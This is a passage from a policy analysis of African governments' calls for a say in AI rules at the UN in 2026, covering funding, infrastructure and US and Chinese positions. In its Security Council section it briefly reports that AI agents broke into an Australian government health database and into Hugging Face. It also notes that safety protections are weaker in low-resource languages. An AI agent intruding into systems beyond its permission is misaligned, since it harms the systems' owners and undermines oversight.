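Ruto told the Assembly that every member has one vote, yet on war and peace five countries hold "a permanent power that the other 188 do not". Africa has 54 UN members, more than a quarter of the total, but no permanent seat on the Security Council. Capital FM, a Nairobi radio station, quotes him as saying that Africans are "permanently discussed but permanently excluded". He blamed this on the Council's origins in 1945, when colonial powers still ruled much of the continent. He said political and financial reform are both about whether the institutions that "govern our common future" live up to the equality they proclaim.

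AI would be a natural third example. allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026), a Capital FM preview from 22 September, listed it among the interests Ruto would push in New York, along with energy, manufacturing, health and agriculture. But none of three reports on his speech, two from Capital FM and one from UN News that allAfrica also carries, mentions AI. He may have touched on it briefly, but reports mostly about representation would probably have included a request for African seats in AI bodies. Any Kenyan request for such seats is therefore inferred from Ruto's argument about the Council, as he is not known to have made one.

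*Kenya’s Ruto punches from the shoulder as UNGA winds down* (Versi, 2026), in the magazine New African, presents long quotations as Ruto's latest speech, but it refers to the 80th session, which was the previous year's. The quotations match the official text of his address of 24 September 2025. *Kenya’s Ruto punches from the shoulder as UNGA winds down. Part 2* (Versi, 2026) continues with the same text, including a remark that "technological disruption outpaces governance", which readers could easily take for a comment on AI in 2026. *Statement by His Excellency William S. Ruto* (Ruto, 2025) mentions AI by name only once, in a list of sectors that Kenya was adapting to climate change.

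Korir Sing'oei, the top civil servant in Kenya's foreign ministry, made the link to AI in a September 2025 opinion article for Citizen Digital, *Africa’s inclusion indispensable to a just and effective global order*. He named AI among the problems that need "inclusive, representative, and responsive institutions". The article is good evidence of how Kenya's government thinks, but it is a year older than the speech.

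### South Africa's request

Lamola made the clearest African request for a say in AI rules in his speech on 24 September. "Africa must have a stake in shaping the rules," he said, according to *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026). He connected this with Africa's critical minerals, some of which are used in electronics and batteries, and with the need to process more of them on the continent.

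His call for African participation in AI research supports this request, because a government can't contribute much to a technical negotiation without people who understand the technology.

It makes more sense to base the right to a seat on who has to live with the results than on who has minerals. On the same day, Prime Minister Mia Mottley of Barbados said a technology that will affect every state needs rules "that every State has had the opportunity to shape". Minerals might give some African governments bargaining power, but a right based on them would give the Democratic Republic of the Congo, with its cobalt, a bigger say than Malawi.

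### Legitimacy and fit

Mottley's principle needs limits. The US Congress does not need Ghana's permission to regulate an American company, even though Ghanaians use its products. The principle is most persuasive for rules that are presented as global or that decide who else may have the technology. Pakistan's foreign minister, Mohammad Ishaq Dar, gave an example of the second kind when he warned that slowing down the most advanced AI "must not become a new form of gatekeeping". If a few governments agreed on a slowdown, they would also be deciding when everyone else got access.

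A more practical argument is that African companies that want to sell abroad have to deal with several systems of AI governance, none of which was designed for their home markets. Research ICT Africa's *Understanding the AI Governance Dialogue and what it means for Africans* (2026) describes a patchwork of approaches. The European Union regulates AI according to risk, the United States relies on sector guidelines and industry self-regulation, and China builds AI into state planning. Most developing countries start from what AI could do for farming, health and education.

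Rules can also rest on assumptions that don't hold in many countries. A duty to report incidents to the national AI regulator does little in a country without one, and a safety test in English can miss dangerous answers in Hausa or Amharic. Someone from an affected country would probably notice such problems early. Africans may also face different problems. *Priorities for Africa* (Tombe and Kilungu, 2026) says the continent is particularly exposed to dependence on foreign technology, harmful data extraction and exploitative working conditions. Governments with large AI companies have less reason to put these problems first.

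Tombe and Kilungu think weapons that select and attack targets without a human decision may offer the most compelling case for global rules. They cite armed drones in Libya, Ethiopia, Mali and Sudan, although most systems in use in Africa are only semi-autonomous. They want the African Union to take part in the UN's talks on such weapons. A bigger role in the UN's new AI bodies would not achieve that, because the Scientific Panel does not cover military AI.

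AI rules could still suit African countries without their governments helping to draft them, if the drafters consulted African experts or left the details to each country. The Global Center on AI Governance's *Submission to the UN call for written input* favours broad principles and flexible frameworks over "granular, prescriptive rules", so that African countries can design their own. It also calls for red lines based on human rights, ideally in a global convention. Being left out of the drafting matters more for red lines than for flexible rules, because no country can adjust a red line.

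### What a say can mean

A government that asks for "a say" could want as little as an invitation or as much as a veto. The table sorts the African requests of September 2026 by what each would give the country that made it.

| Form of say | What it allows | What African countries have | Request in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attendance | Speaking and hearing others | All may attend the Global Dialogue | DR Congo backed the Dialogue |
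| Expert membership | Shaping the evidence | Eight of the Scientific Panel's 40 members | South Africa came close by asking for a part in research |
| Drafting | Shaping a text before others decide on it | Some leading roles | South Africa asked for a stake in shaping the rules |
| Vote | Helping to pass or defeat a text | One vote each in the General Assembly | None specific to AI |
| Veto | Blocking a text alone | None | None for AI |

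Attendance is the easiest form of participation to grant and gives a government the least. Governments that attend can gain more if the organisers give them part of the work. At the Global Dialogue in July, for instance, Gabon's digital economy minister, Marc-Alexandre Doumba, co-chaired one group of themes, according to a United Nations transcript.

Expert members can influence what governments believe about AI. Kenyan coverage sometimes treats an expert's seat as the country's own. For example, Citizen Digital's *Kenya takes centre stage in shaping Africa’s AI future* (2025) says Kenya "served" on the UN's earlier advisory body on AI, but members of that body sat as individuals, as the Panel's members do.

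Helping to draft AI rules probably matters more than it sounds, because a text's definitions, exceptions and deadlines are mostly fixed by the time governments vote on it or sign it. Kenya has had this kind of influence. In September 2025 it was leading the negotiations on AI and data governance for the Group of 77 and China, according to Citizen Digital. Digital Watch records that Kenya and Albania were also leading the UN's review of its World Summit on the Information Society, a long-running process on internet access and digital development.

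Lamola's call for a "stake in shaping the rules" sounds most like a request to help draft them, but in the reported remarks he did not name a body, a number of seats or a procedure. Other governments can therefore easily support the request without committing to anything they could be held to. Prime Minister Judith Suminwa Tuluka of DR Congo was more specific when she backed the Dialogue and a proposed fund for capacity-building, but the Dialogue is already open to her country. Nigeria asked for partnership in its address, which need not include any say in the rules.

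### How far African states are left out

In 2024, the UN's advisory body looked at seven AI initiatives outside the UN, including the principles of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, and the declaration from Britain's 2023 AI Safety Summit. UN DESA's *UN Opens Historic Debate on Global AI Governance* reports that the body found 118 countries belonged to none of the initiatives and only seven, all developed, belonged to all of them. The advisory body counted 48 African countries among the 118. The six African countries in at least one initiative were Egypt, Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda, Senegal and South Africa.

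Since then the UN has created the Global Dialogue, so every African state now has access to at least one forum on AI. African membership in forums outside the UN has grown more slowly. The Global Partnership on AI, which supports research and technical cooperation, has 44 member countries, according to Tombe and Kilungu. When it merged with the OECD's work on AI in 2024, Senegal was the only African member.

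Lillian Nalwoga, writing for the African internet policy organisation CIPESA, counts eleven African governments that endorsed the declaration of the AI summit India hosted in February 2026. That means at least eleven African countries have joined an international AI initiative outside the UN, up from six in 2024, but still only about a fifth of the continent's countries.

India had promoted its summit as a chance for developing countries to work together, and Nalwoga criticises how few Africans were prominent there. Only two African countries, Mauritius and Seychelles, sent their leaders, while Rwanda, Kenya, Egypt and Togo sent ministers. Rwanda had also co-chaired the working group on skills. Nalwoga takes the small number of endorsements as a sign that the organisers consulted Africans too little or that the agenda did not match African priorities.

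At least some of the absences have a simpler explanation. Nalwoga herself mentions that African governments have little money for international meetings and coordinate poorly. A government that the G7 never invites needs the members to let it in, but one that could go to New Delhi and doesn't may need travel money, or a minister who thinks the trip is worthwhile.

Africans are much better represented on the UN's Scientific Panel. Tombe and Kilungu count eight Africans among its 40 members, or 20 per cent. Africa would have about eleven places if the UN allocated them by number of member states, and seven or eight if it allocated them by population, since roughly 18 per cent of the world's people live there. It is therefore hard to argue that the Panel excludes Africans, although it is also the body furthest from making rules.

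### The comparison with the Security Council

African governments have had a common position on the Security Council since 2005. They want at least two permanent seats, with a veto for as long as other permanent members have one, and more elected seats. allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026), a Capital FM report from 24 September, says they want five additional elected seats. Ruto asked for two in his 2025 address, which is more likely to be right, because Africa already has three and two more would bring the total to five.

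They have made little progress. Ruto pointed out that formal negotiations on reforming the Council began seventeen years ago. Any change to its membership requires an amendment to the UN Charter, which two-thirds of the members must ratify, including all five permanent members. Each of those five, which have the most to lose, can therefore block a change. Muinde, in *Ruto shines at global stage, yet many questions linger*, doubts Ruto's sincerity and thinks he may underestimate how deep-rooted the existing system is.

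The lesson for AI is to ask for seats early, while governments are discussing new institutions. On 21 September, Finland and Norway launched an appeal for independent evaluation of the most advanced models, common standards and work towards a possible international institution. Norway's government says 22 leaders supported it at the launch. If a small group of founders designed such an institution, they could give themselves a permanent advantage, as the winners of the Second World War did in 1945. African governments would find it much easier to influence the membership rules before anyone adopted them. I think this is the strongest reason to ask for seats now, even though the people holding them would have little to decide yet.

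The comparison with the Security Council is limited because no AI body can issue binding orders as the Council can. A seat on an AI body is therefore easier to get and worth less.

### The objection that Africa has no single interest

Africa's 54 governments disagree about AI, as South Africa's and Nigeria's statements showed. A country that mines cobalt, one that hopes to host data centres and one with hardly any reliable electricity will also want different things from AI rules. It may therefore be unclear what an "African" seat would represent.

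A government's interests can also conflict with those of its citizens. Tombe and Kilungu describe how, during Kenya's mass protests against tax rises in 2024, networks of accounts spread pro-government hashtags with duplicated text and AI-generated images. They treat this as an abuse of AI by the state. A government that uses AI this way has little reason to press for rules against the practice, so giving it a seat might not help the protesters.

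But no other region has a single interest either. European governments often disagree about technology, and nobody concludes that they should stay out of the negotiations. If being affected by the rules gives a country the right to a say in them, it has that right whether or not its neighbours agree with it. Conflicts between governments and their citizens also occur outside Africa, and they are a reason to include independent experts and civil-society groups as well as governments. Nalwoga complains that the Indian summit sidelined such experts and groups from Africa.

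The objection is more serious for seats that countries would have to share. In the General Assembly, Kenya and Nigeria can vote differently. If a new AI institution had two seats for the continent, African governments would have to decide who filled them, for how long and on whose instructions. They have agreed for twenty years that they want seats on the Security Council, but agreeing on how to use seats is harder.

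Disagreement also weakens African governments in negotiations, whatever their rights. Research ICT Africa warns that they will keep negotiating one by one with much stronger blocs unless they adopt a binding common framework based on the African Union's AI strategy. It wants African delegations to bring a coordinated position to the Global Dialogue and insist on that strategy as a reference point. A short list of shared demands, such as tests in African languages and limits on taking data out of the continent, would give African drafters something to put into a text even if their governments disagreed on other points.

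## The case for tying AI rules to development

A rule that AI systems must pass tests in African languages would do little for a country that cannot run the tests. Running them takes people to write the questions in Hausa or Amharic, money for computers, and a public body able to reject a system that fails. Supporters of tying AI rules to development therefore want money, infrastructure and training to come with the rules.

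UN officials and scientists have made the case for tying AI rules to development more directly than African leaders did in September 2026. In July, the UN's Scientific Panel warned that poorer countries may be unable to build, inspect or audit the AI they increasingly depend on, as The Next Web (2026) reports. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, said the benefits of AI "land where institutions, skills and data already exist", according to the United Nations. On 23 November, at a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, Barbados, Guterres asked governments to start talks on a framework for managing AI risks. He wanted it to include support so that every country can put safety measures and standards "into practice", according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026).

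The argument is strongest for rules on how people use AI within their own country, where local capacity matters most. An American regulator is unlikely to check whether a clinic's chatbot gives dangerous advice in Chichewa, Malawi's most widely spoken language. But if the United States made a company fix a model that helps people build biological weapons, Malawians would be safer even if Malawi had no AI inspectors.

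Money and institutions do not guarantee good rules either. Boechat (2026), in *UN Panel Urges Global South Countries to build AI Systems*, reports that 83 per cent of OECD members have a body responsible for AI in the public sector, but only 39 per cent require a risk assessment before a system goes into use. A donor could easily fund a new AI regulator in Africa that has staff but no duty to check AI systems.

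### Seychelles, Namibia and Senegal in New York

President Patrick Herminie of Seychelles called for more investment in digital infrastructure, energy, connectivity and innovation, according to XOL Africa's *Seychelles president calls for integrated approach to Africa’s digital transformation* (2026). Planning these together makes sense because a data centre needs reliable power and its customers need an internet connection.

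Herminie was speaking at the Forward Africa Leaders Symposium at the Harvard Club of New York during High-Level Week. The African Peer Review Mechanism, an African Union body that assesses how well member states are governed, supported the event. Seychelles Nation's *President Herminie urges stronger digital integration* (2026) reports that the audience included people from the World Bank, development lenders and private companies. Unlike the General Assembly, these institutions finance power lines and cables, so they were a good audience for the request.

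Herminie is not known to have mentioned AI at the symposium or in his general debate speech. State House Seychelles' *President Herminie Calls for Renewed Trust and Stronger Multilateralism* describes a speech about peace, Security Council reform, crime at sea and climate change. His symposium remarks are still relevant because AI depends on the things he asked for.

On 22 September, President Netumbo Nandi-Ndaitwah of Namibia co-chaired a side event on the first two years of the Pact for the Future, the 2024 agreement that includes the Global Digital Compact. Presidents Bassirou Diomaye Faye of Senegal and William Ruto of Kenya attended, along with Uganda's vice-president, Jessica Alupo, and officials from the African Union and the UN.

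Only two contributions mentioned AI, according to allAfrica's *Africa Demands Action* (2026), which carries a report from the Namibian newspaper New Era. Guy Ryder, the UN's under-secretary-general for policy, listed AI among the areas where the Pact had brought progress, and said the Compact was creating a framework for international cooperation on it. South Africa's representatives said young Africans should be at the centre of AI research and innovation, but neither they nor Ryder proposed any rules.

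The three presidents mostly talked about finance. Nandi-Ndaitwah said "we are not asking for free money" and called for fairness and a bigger African role in reforming the international financial system. She also thought the Pact could help with digital transformation. Faye listed Africa's problems as poor infrastructure, too little industry, unemployment, debt and difficulty raising money. He wanted African countries to have more influence in global institutions.

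Ruto, who spoke for a trade bloc of eastern and southern African countries, proposed a single African report on whether the Pact's commitments were producing results, to be ready before the Pact's review in 2028. He did not mention AI, but such a report could be useful there too. The Compact's promises of help with AI include no amounts, so it is hard to show that anyone has broken them. It would be easier if African countries agreed on a count of the money, computing power and training they had received.

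The presidents of Namibia, Senegal and Seychelles made the case for development but, as far as the reports show, did not connect it with AI rules.

### The size of the gap

About two billion people, or 24 per cent of the world's population, were still offline in 2026, according to Boechat. Between April and June, 28.8 per cent of working-age people in the Global North used generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content), compared with 16.2 per cent in the Global South. The Global South includes countries much richer than most in Africa, so the African figure is probably lower.

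The gap in infrastructure is much wider than the gap in use, because anyone with a phone and a connection can use a chatbot that runs in another continent. Industry estimates commonly put Africa's share of the world's data-centre capacity at less than 1 per cent, while its share of the world's population is about 18 per cent. Taking the data-centre share as a full 1 per cent, the comparison works out as follows:

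- Africa has 1 per cent of the capacity for 18 per cent of the people, which is about 0.06 of the world average per person.
- Everyone else has 99 per cent of the capacity for 82 per cent of the people, or about 1.2 times the world average per person.
- Dividing 1.2 by 0.06, before rounding, gives about 22. A person outside Africa therefore has on average about 22 times as much data-centre capacity as a person in Africa.

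For Africa's share of capacity to match its share of population, its capacity would have to grow about 22-fold while everyone else built nothing.

This ratio is a rough guide to the shortage of AI capacity, because data centres also store films and run banking systems. African companies can rent computing power in Europe, and it would be wasteful for every country to build its own. But renting means paying in foreign currency and can leave sensitive data under another country's laws. A government that wants to keep health records in the country needs some capacity there.

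Electricity is a more basic shortage. Selma Haddadi, the deputy head of the African Union Commission, told the Pact event that 50 million more people in Africa had gained access to electricity in two years. The usual estimate is that about 600 million Africans still lack it. At the pace Haddadi described, connecting them would take 24 years even if the population stopped growing. Claver Gatete, who heads the UN's Economic Commission for Africa, asked in July how a country could industrialise without reliable electricity, and said it could not compete in the digital economy with millions of people offline (Gatete (2026), in *Statement by Mr. Claver Gatete*).

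### What African governments asked for and who could provide it

The table sorts the main African requests of 2026 by what they would supply. Some were about development in general, and two came from speeches outside New York.

| Need | Request from an African leader | Who could pay or provide | UN instrument in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | DR Congo backed a fund for AI capacity-building | Governments and philanthropies | Global Fund on AI proposed; a small pooled fund exists |
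| Computing power | South Africa asked BRICS for investment in "sovereign AI capacity" | Governments, companies and philanthropies | No dedicated fund; shared regional pools proposed |
| Connectivity and power | Seychelles asked for investment in both | Governments, development banks and private operators | None specific to AI |
| Skills | Ghana asked for help with digital skills, in Dubai | Universities, governments and companies | A new network of national institutions |
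| Data and languages | None reported in September | Local researchers, with public or donor money | Advice from the Scientific Panel |
| Technology transfer | Nigeria asked for it in the climate part of its address | The companies and governments that own the technology | The Compact encourages open models but creates no duty |

The most concrete plan for computing power came from the Bridgetown summit, where participants proposed shared regional pools of GPUs, the specialised chips that most AI runs on. Governments, businesses and philanthropies would jointly fund them, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). A pool could save money because users in ten countries could keep expensive chips in use, while one country's universities might leave them idle for much of the week. The countries would still have to agree on where to put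 the chips, who gets time on them and who pays for the electricity.

Training people is cheaper than buying chips, and African governments already help organise it. Kenya and Saudi Arabia were early backers of an AI capacity-building network in which governments nominate national institutions to work together. Digital Watch's *Panel Discussion AI & Cybersecurity*, an account of a session at India's AI summit in February, lists fourteen countries that had nominated institutions, including six from Africa: Ethiopia, Guinea, Kenya, Rwanda, Senegal and South Africa.

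Data in local languages may offer the best value of all, but no African leader is reported to have asked for it in September. AI models perform much worse in many African languages than in English or French. Users can also get around a model's safety protections more easily in some languages with little training data, according to UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, a UN summary of the Scientific Panel's November 2026 brief. The Panel suggests that native speakers help write evaluation sets, the test questions used to check a model's answers.

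A government with a good evaluation set can use it to compare every supplier and test each new version of a model. The Panel's members say in their brief that data and its governance have the highest reuse value of any investment in AI capacity but currently get the least money. They also say that developers can adapt language models at modest cost using open models, rented computing power and carefully selected local data (Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026)). Foreign companies can also help. In September, Morocco's digital ministry and the French company Mistral AI announced two tools that recognise Arabic dialects, including Moroccan Darija.

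Technology transfer is the hardest request to meet because the owner has to agree. A company that releases a model's weights gives others a working copy but not the staff or experience needed to build the next one. A licence can include staff training, though a company has little commercial reason to train future competitors.

### Plans to pay for AI capacity

In 2025, Guterres issued a report on voluntary ways to fund AI capacity-building, as the Compact had requested. The report sorted countries into five levels, from "AI nascent" to "AI developers". The proposed Global Fund on AI, with an initial target of $1 billion to $3 billion, could move a group of countries from the lowest level to the next in two to four years, according to Digital Watch's *UN Secretary-General report outlines voluntary financing options for AI capacity building*. The fund would aim to give every country a minimum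 of skills, computing power, data and models, along with a national strategy. Governments and philanthropies would provide most of the money through voluntary contributions.

At the summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Guterres called for a fund of 3 billion dollars, the top of that range. He said this was less than one per cent of the annual revenue of a single technology company, according to the United Nations. In late November the fund was still a proposal. Guterres, its most prominent supporter, leaves office at the end of December.

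Three billion dollars is also a small sum for so many countries, about 22 million dollars each if divided equally among the 134 members of the Group of 77. That could pay for a good deal of training, language data and rented computing power, but it would hardly begin to fix an electricity grid. The fund is better suited to bringing the poorest countries up to a basic level than to closing the infrastructure gap.

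The UN already has a smaller pooled fund, the Digital Cooperation Fund, which several of its agencies use. One part covers cooperation on AI governance, including support for the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue. The other covers digital public infrastructure, such as shared systems for digital identity and payments (Digital Cooperation Fund's *2025 Annual Report* (2026)). Neither part is designed to buy large amounts of computing power.

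Voluntary funding also risks creating conflicts of interest. A company that donates to an AI fund might steer it towards training people on the company's own products, in countries whose governments are supposed to regulate that company. Tech Policy Press' *UN Reaches Consensus on AI* argues that any new fund must have safeguards against such conflicts. It also describes the UN's digital office, which supports the Panel and the Dialogue, as heavily reliant on voluntary funding.

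African institutions have plans of their own. The African Development Bank and the UN Development Programme launched the AI 10 Billion Initiative in Nairobi in February 2026. Officials from both met in Abidjan in October to move it "from launch to delivery" (UNDP, 2026). Work will start in five countries (Whitehead, 2026, *AfDB and UNDP Move AI 10 Billion Into Implementation*). Akinwumi Adesina, a former president of the bank, has proposed another $10 billion fund to anchor a wider $50 billion plan (Whitehead, 2026, *Adesina Proposes $10bn Fund to Put Africa at the Front*). The Kigali declaration of 2025 had already set a target of $60 billion.

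These targets are much larger than the UN's, but setting a target doesn't guarantee the money, and several overlapping funds may ask the same donors. The African Observatory on Responsible AI, which consulted experts across the continent, complains that AI governance initiatives in Africa often "start from ground zero, build up, run out of funds, and collapse". It would rather strengthen and connect existing institutions. On this evidence, a modest budget that arrives every year would probably do more good than another large funding announcement.

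### Forms of benefit-sharing

Benefit-sharing means passing some of the gains from AI to countries that do not own the leading systems. It can take several forms, which would have quite different effects on, for example, a health ministry in Malawi that wants a medical advice service in Chichewa.

With subsidised access, a company or donor would pay part of the cost of using a foreign model. The ministry could start quickly, but the subsidy might end after clinics came to depend on the service. The ministry would also learn little about how the model works.

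With shared compute, researchers in Malawi could use a regional pool of chips to adapt an open model. This would take longer and need more skilled people, but the ministry would have a system that local staff could inspect and keep running if a foreign supplier withdrew.

Under a payment-for-data arrangement, a company that wanted recordings of Chichewa speech would pay the speakers or a public body acting for them. Setting a price is hard because developers train a large model on so much material that they can't easily tell how much one language added to its value.

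Taxes or levies would raise money from AI companies' sales or profits. The Malawian government could tax what foreign companies earn from customers in Malawi, or other governments could collect a levy and pass on a share. One advantage of tax revenue is that a government does not have to ask a donor for it each year. But Malawi's market is small, so its own tax would raise little and it would gain more from an international levy.

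No African leader is reported to have asked in September for subsidised access, payment for data or a levy on AI. Ramaphosa's call for investment in sovereign capacity comes closest to a request for shared computing power, although he did not say countries should share it. DR Congo supported a fund that could pay for access or computing power.

Nandi-Ndaitwah and Ruto came closest to asking for taxes. Both wanted governments to finish negotiating the UN Framework Convention on International Tax Cooperation, a proposed treaty on how countries tax cross-border income. The negotiators are also working on a protocol about cross-border services in the digital economy, which could eventually help African governments tax foreign AI companies, but neither president is reported to have linked the treaty to taxing AI.

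The most specific requests came from experts. The African Observatory on Responsible AI wants a global fund for computing power in developing countries, especially fragile states. It also wants Africans to receive a "fair share" of the economic value created with their data and knowledge. For the workers AI depends on, it wants fair wages and safe conditions.

### Whether limits on frontier AI would slow access

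Requests for safer AI and for more AI can conflict. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told the Bridgetown summit by video that AI was in some ways "moving faster than the speed of safety", but that it needed to spread faster in the global South. Microsoft benefits when AI spreads, but the concern about access is reasonable. If the most capable AI models had to pass long tests before release, customers in Nairobi would wait along with everyone else. Companies might also skip small markets where following the rules would cost more than the likely sales.

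Limits on open models could hurt African developers more, because these models are often the cheapest ones they can adapt. The conflict can also arise when governments use access to their markets to enforce rules. French President Emmanuel Macron said companies should have to accept the principles of the Paris Call for AI Security before selling in a market. By late November, 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed it, according to allAfrica. An AI company would probably accept such a condition to keep its European customers, but it might leave Malawi if that country imposed the condition alone.

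The Scientific Panel gives a good reply to the objection in its November brief. It says frontier models are not the only route to AI capacity, and that their effect on the productivity of whole economies is still uncertain. Countries can build systems for narrow tasks or adapt open models while others put safeguards on frontier models. According to UNIN, task-specific systems have already produced documented benefits in health and agriculture. An app that helps farmers identify a crop disease would work just as well if the next frontier model came out six months late, and people without an internet connection would not benefit from the newer model anyway.

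The reply is less convincing over the long term. Developers of small, cheap models often borrow methods from frontier models, so a long halt at the frontier would eventually slow progress on the cheaper ones too. If frontier AI could help scientists find a malaria drug, delaying it would also mean more deaths, many of them in Africa. Poorer countries therefore have good reason to ask that limits apply only above a high level of capability and have review dates. A very capable open model would still be a hard case, because nobody can recall copies once people have downloaded them.

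Slower development would also give regulators in countries with few specialists more time to learn how to test systems and respond to failures. Guterres said in Bridgetown that the evolution of AI models "cannot go faster than the capacity to control their safety". Prime Minister Mia Mottley of Barbados said her government should have, as a condition of sale, a "kill switch" to cut off access to a company's models in an emergency. But a government whose hospitals all depended on one foreign model could hardly use the switch unless it had another system ready and people who knew how to run it.

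## The case against AI rules made at the UN, and China's alternative

Many of the African requests assume that governments should make at least some AI rules together. The US government told the Security Council on 23 September that it rejects global AI governance. China says it supports a UN role and offers poorer countries technology, training and membership of new organisations.

### The Security Council meeting of 23 September

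France used its monthly presidency of the Council to call a meeting of ministers on AI and international security. Britain had convened the Council's first formal meeting on AI in July 2023 and the United States the second in December 2024, according to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025). But the Center on International Cooperation describes the 2026 meeting as the first to focus on safety risks from increasingly capable systems, including loss of human control.

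The Council deals with peace and security, so France had to justify discussing AI there. It argued that AI makes dangerous expertise in cyberattacks, biology and chemistry easier to get. On the day of the meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics. France, Denmark and Greece had already supported a joint statement on AI and security, initiated by Slovenia, on 31 December 2025 (Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era*).

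French foreign minister Jean-Noël Barrot, who chaired the Security Council meeting on AI, said AI's capabilities should grow no faster than people's ability to understand and control the risks. He urged governments to write rules together within the UN and set up a global governance mechanism, according to *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, a report by 尚 and 谭 (2026) for the Chinese news agency Xinhua.

The heads of three AI companies also spoke, including Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents had broken into in July. Sam Altman of OpenAI called for common standards for measuring what AI systems can do. Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, and ways for governments to verify what the most advanced models can do (Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation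 on frontier AI* (2026)).

White House science adviser Michael Kratsios disagreed with France. He said worries about control were no reason to pause AI development or "to constrain it with new global governance structure" (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*). He also warned that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Russia's deputy ambassador took a partly similar position, saying that each state should decide on its own controls and that any dialogue should be between governments and work by consensus.

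China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for solidarity and for giving development and security equal weight. The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026) summarizes China's position as a call for shared global governance. Fu's reported remarks were much less specific than Barrot's.

The Council's three African members in 2026 were the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Liberia and Somalia. Liberia had coordinated the group since 1 August, according to allAfrica's *Liberia Flexes Diplomatic Muscle At UN* (2026). Two days before the AI meeting, it presented a draft handbook to help the three advance common African positions in the Council (allAfrica's *West Africa* (2026)). Neither the Associated Press report by Borenstein and Peltz nor the report by 尚 and 谭 quotes any of the three on AI, so it is unclear whether they answered Kratsios.

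### The American argument

American officials have been making a broader case against global AI rules since early 2025, starting with national authority. Speaking to the Council in September 2025, Kratsios rejected all efforts by international bodies "to assert centralized control and global governance of AI". The Lexington Institute's *Kratsios On AI*, a sympathetic American commentary, reads this as meaning that the UN will not dictate American AI policy. Voters cannot remove a UN body that regulates AI badly, as they can a government.

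African governments can apply the same reasoning to the United States, because Kenyans cannot vote out the US Congress even though its decisions affect the AI models they use. In February, no African government joined the United States in voting against the Scientific Panel's members.

Another objection is that bodies open to every country are slow. For example, governments began discussing autonomous weapons at the UN in Geneva in 2014. On 24 November 2026, Guterres was still asking them to start negotiating a binding agreement, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). AI developers release new models every few months, so a treaty that set technical limits could be out of date before it took effect.

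A framework convention would partly avoid this problem, but governments would still have to agree on it first. A smaller group, such as the G20, might move faster. British foreign secretary Ed Miliband told the Council that Britain would put AI at the centre of its G20 presidency in 2027 and seek a single set of global safety standards. South Africa and the African Union are G20 members, but most African governments would be represented there only through the Union.

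American officials also argue that rules could hold back innovation. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice-President JD Vance said that excessive regulation could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". President Donald Trump sees AI as a race with China. If a rule slowed American companies while Chinese ones secretly ignored it, the United States would be worse off and the world not much safer, which is a serious objection to any agreement that nobody can verify.

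It is less persuasive as an objection to all common rules, because some of the companies that would have to follow them are asking for them. Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) reports that Altman told the Council the most important decisions about AI "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone". Amodei's verification proposal also addresses cheating, but it would require the United States and China to let outsiders examine some of their most valuable technology.

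Censorship is the other main concern. In the same Paris speech, Vance promised that American AI would not become "a tool for authoritarian censorship". Many UN members punish their critics, and China's rules require public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values". If the UN adopted a rule against AI-generated falsehoods, someone would have to decide what was false, and a government could use the rule against its opponents. Africans have reason to share this concern. Uganda and Tanzania, for example, have cut off internet access around recent elections.

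The censorship argument is a good reason to keep UN rules away from political speech, but it has little bearing on a ban on AI-designed biological weapons or a duty to report that an AI agent has broken into a hospital's computers.

The American position could change with the presidency. In March 2024, under President Joe Biden, the United States led the General Assembly's first resolution on AI. At the Council that December, a British diplomat thanked the United States for its "international leadership" on AI governance (Kariuki, in *AI presents significant opportunities to support international peace and security*). Even the Trump administration accepts some international cooperation, including a narrow arrangement with China on AI incidents.

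### What the United States offers instead

Kratsios told the Council that the United States wanted its allies and partners "to share in the benefits of this technology". It proposes to do this mainly through trade. In July 2025, Trump ordered the creation of the American AI Exports Program, under which groups of companies offer foreign buyers complete packages of chips, data centres, models, security and applications. American government agencies can support the sales with loans and guarantees. In February 2026 the administration also announced a Tech Corps to send American volunteers with technical skills to partner countries.

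For an African government, the attraction is speed. A health ministry could buy a working system, with someone to maintain it, without waiting for the UN to agree on a fund. In its address to the Assembly, Nigeria took a position fairly close to this approach, asking for partnership on AI but not for UN rules. Kratsios's offer also lets each government choose its own pace, which a universal rule might not. One country could bring AI into its clinics quickly while its neighbour waits.

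Rwanda's prime minister, Justin Nsengiyumva, in effect gave the African reply when he distinguished between taking part in the AI economy and being a market for it. A country that buys a complete American package can use AI, but most of the profit and technical experience may stay with the seller. The buyer can ask for local jobs, training or a data centre in the country. A large market such as Nigeria has a reasonable chance of getting them, but Malawi has much less to bargain with. Research ICT Africa's warning about African governments negotiating one by one applies here.

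The United States can also change the terms of access by itself. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have limited how many advanced AI chips most African countries could import. The Trump administration scrapped it in May, before companies had to comply. African governments had no vote on either decision, though African buyers benefited from the second.

### China's offer

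China presents its approach as the opposite of the American one. In October 2023, President Xi Jinping launched a Global AI Governance Initiative, which called for all countries to have equal rights to develop and use AI, whatever their size or political system. It also supported talks within the UN on an international institution to govern AI. China led the General Assembly's July 2024 resolution on AI capacity-building, which more than 140 countries co-sponsored.

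The resolution also called for a "non-discriminatory business environment" for AI. This suits poorer countries that want access to the technology. It also suits China, which objects to American limits on the sale of advanced chips, so China's support for the UN partly serves its own interests.

China has also promoted several bodies of its own:

| Body | Origin | Purpose | African connection |
|---|---|---|---|
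| Group of Friends for International Cooperation on AI Capacity-Building | First met at the UN in December 2024 | Diplomatic support for training and technical help | Zambia co-chairs it with China |
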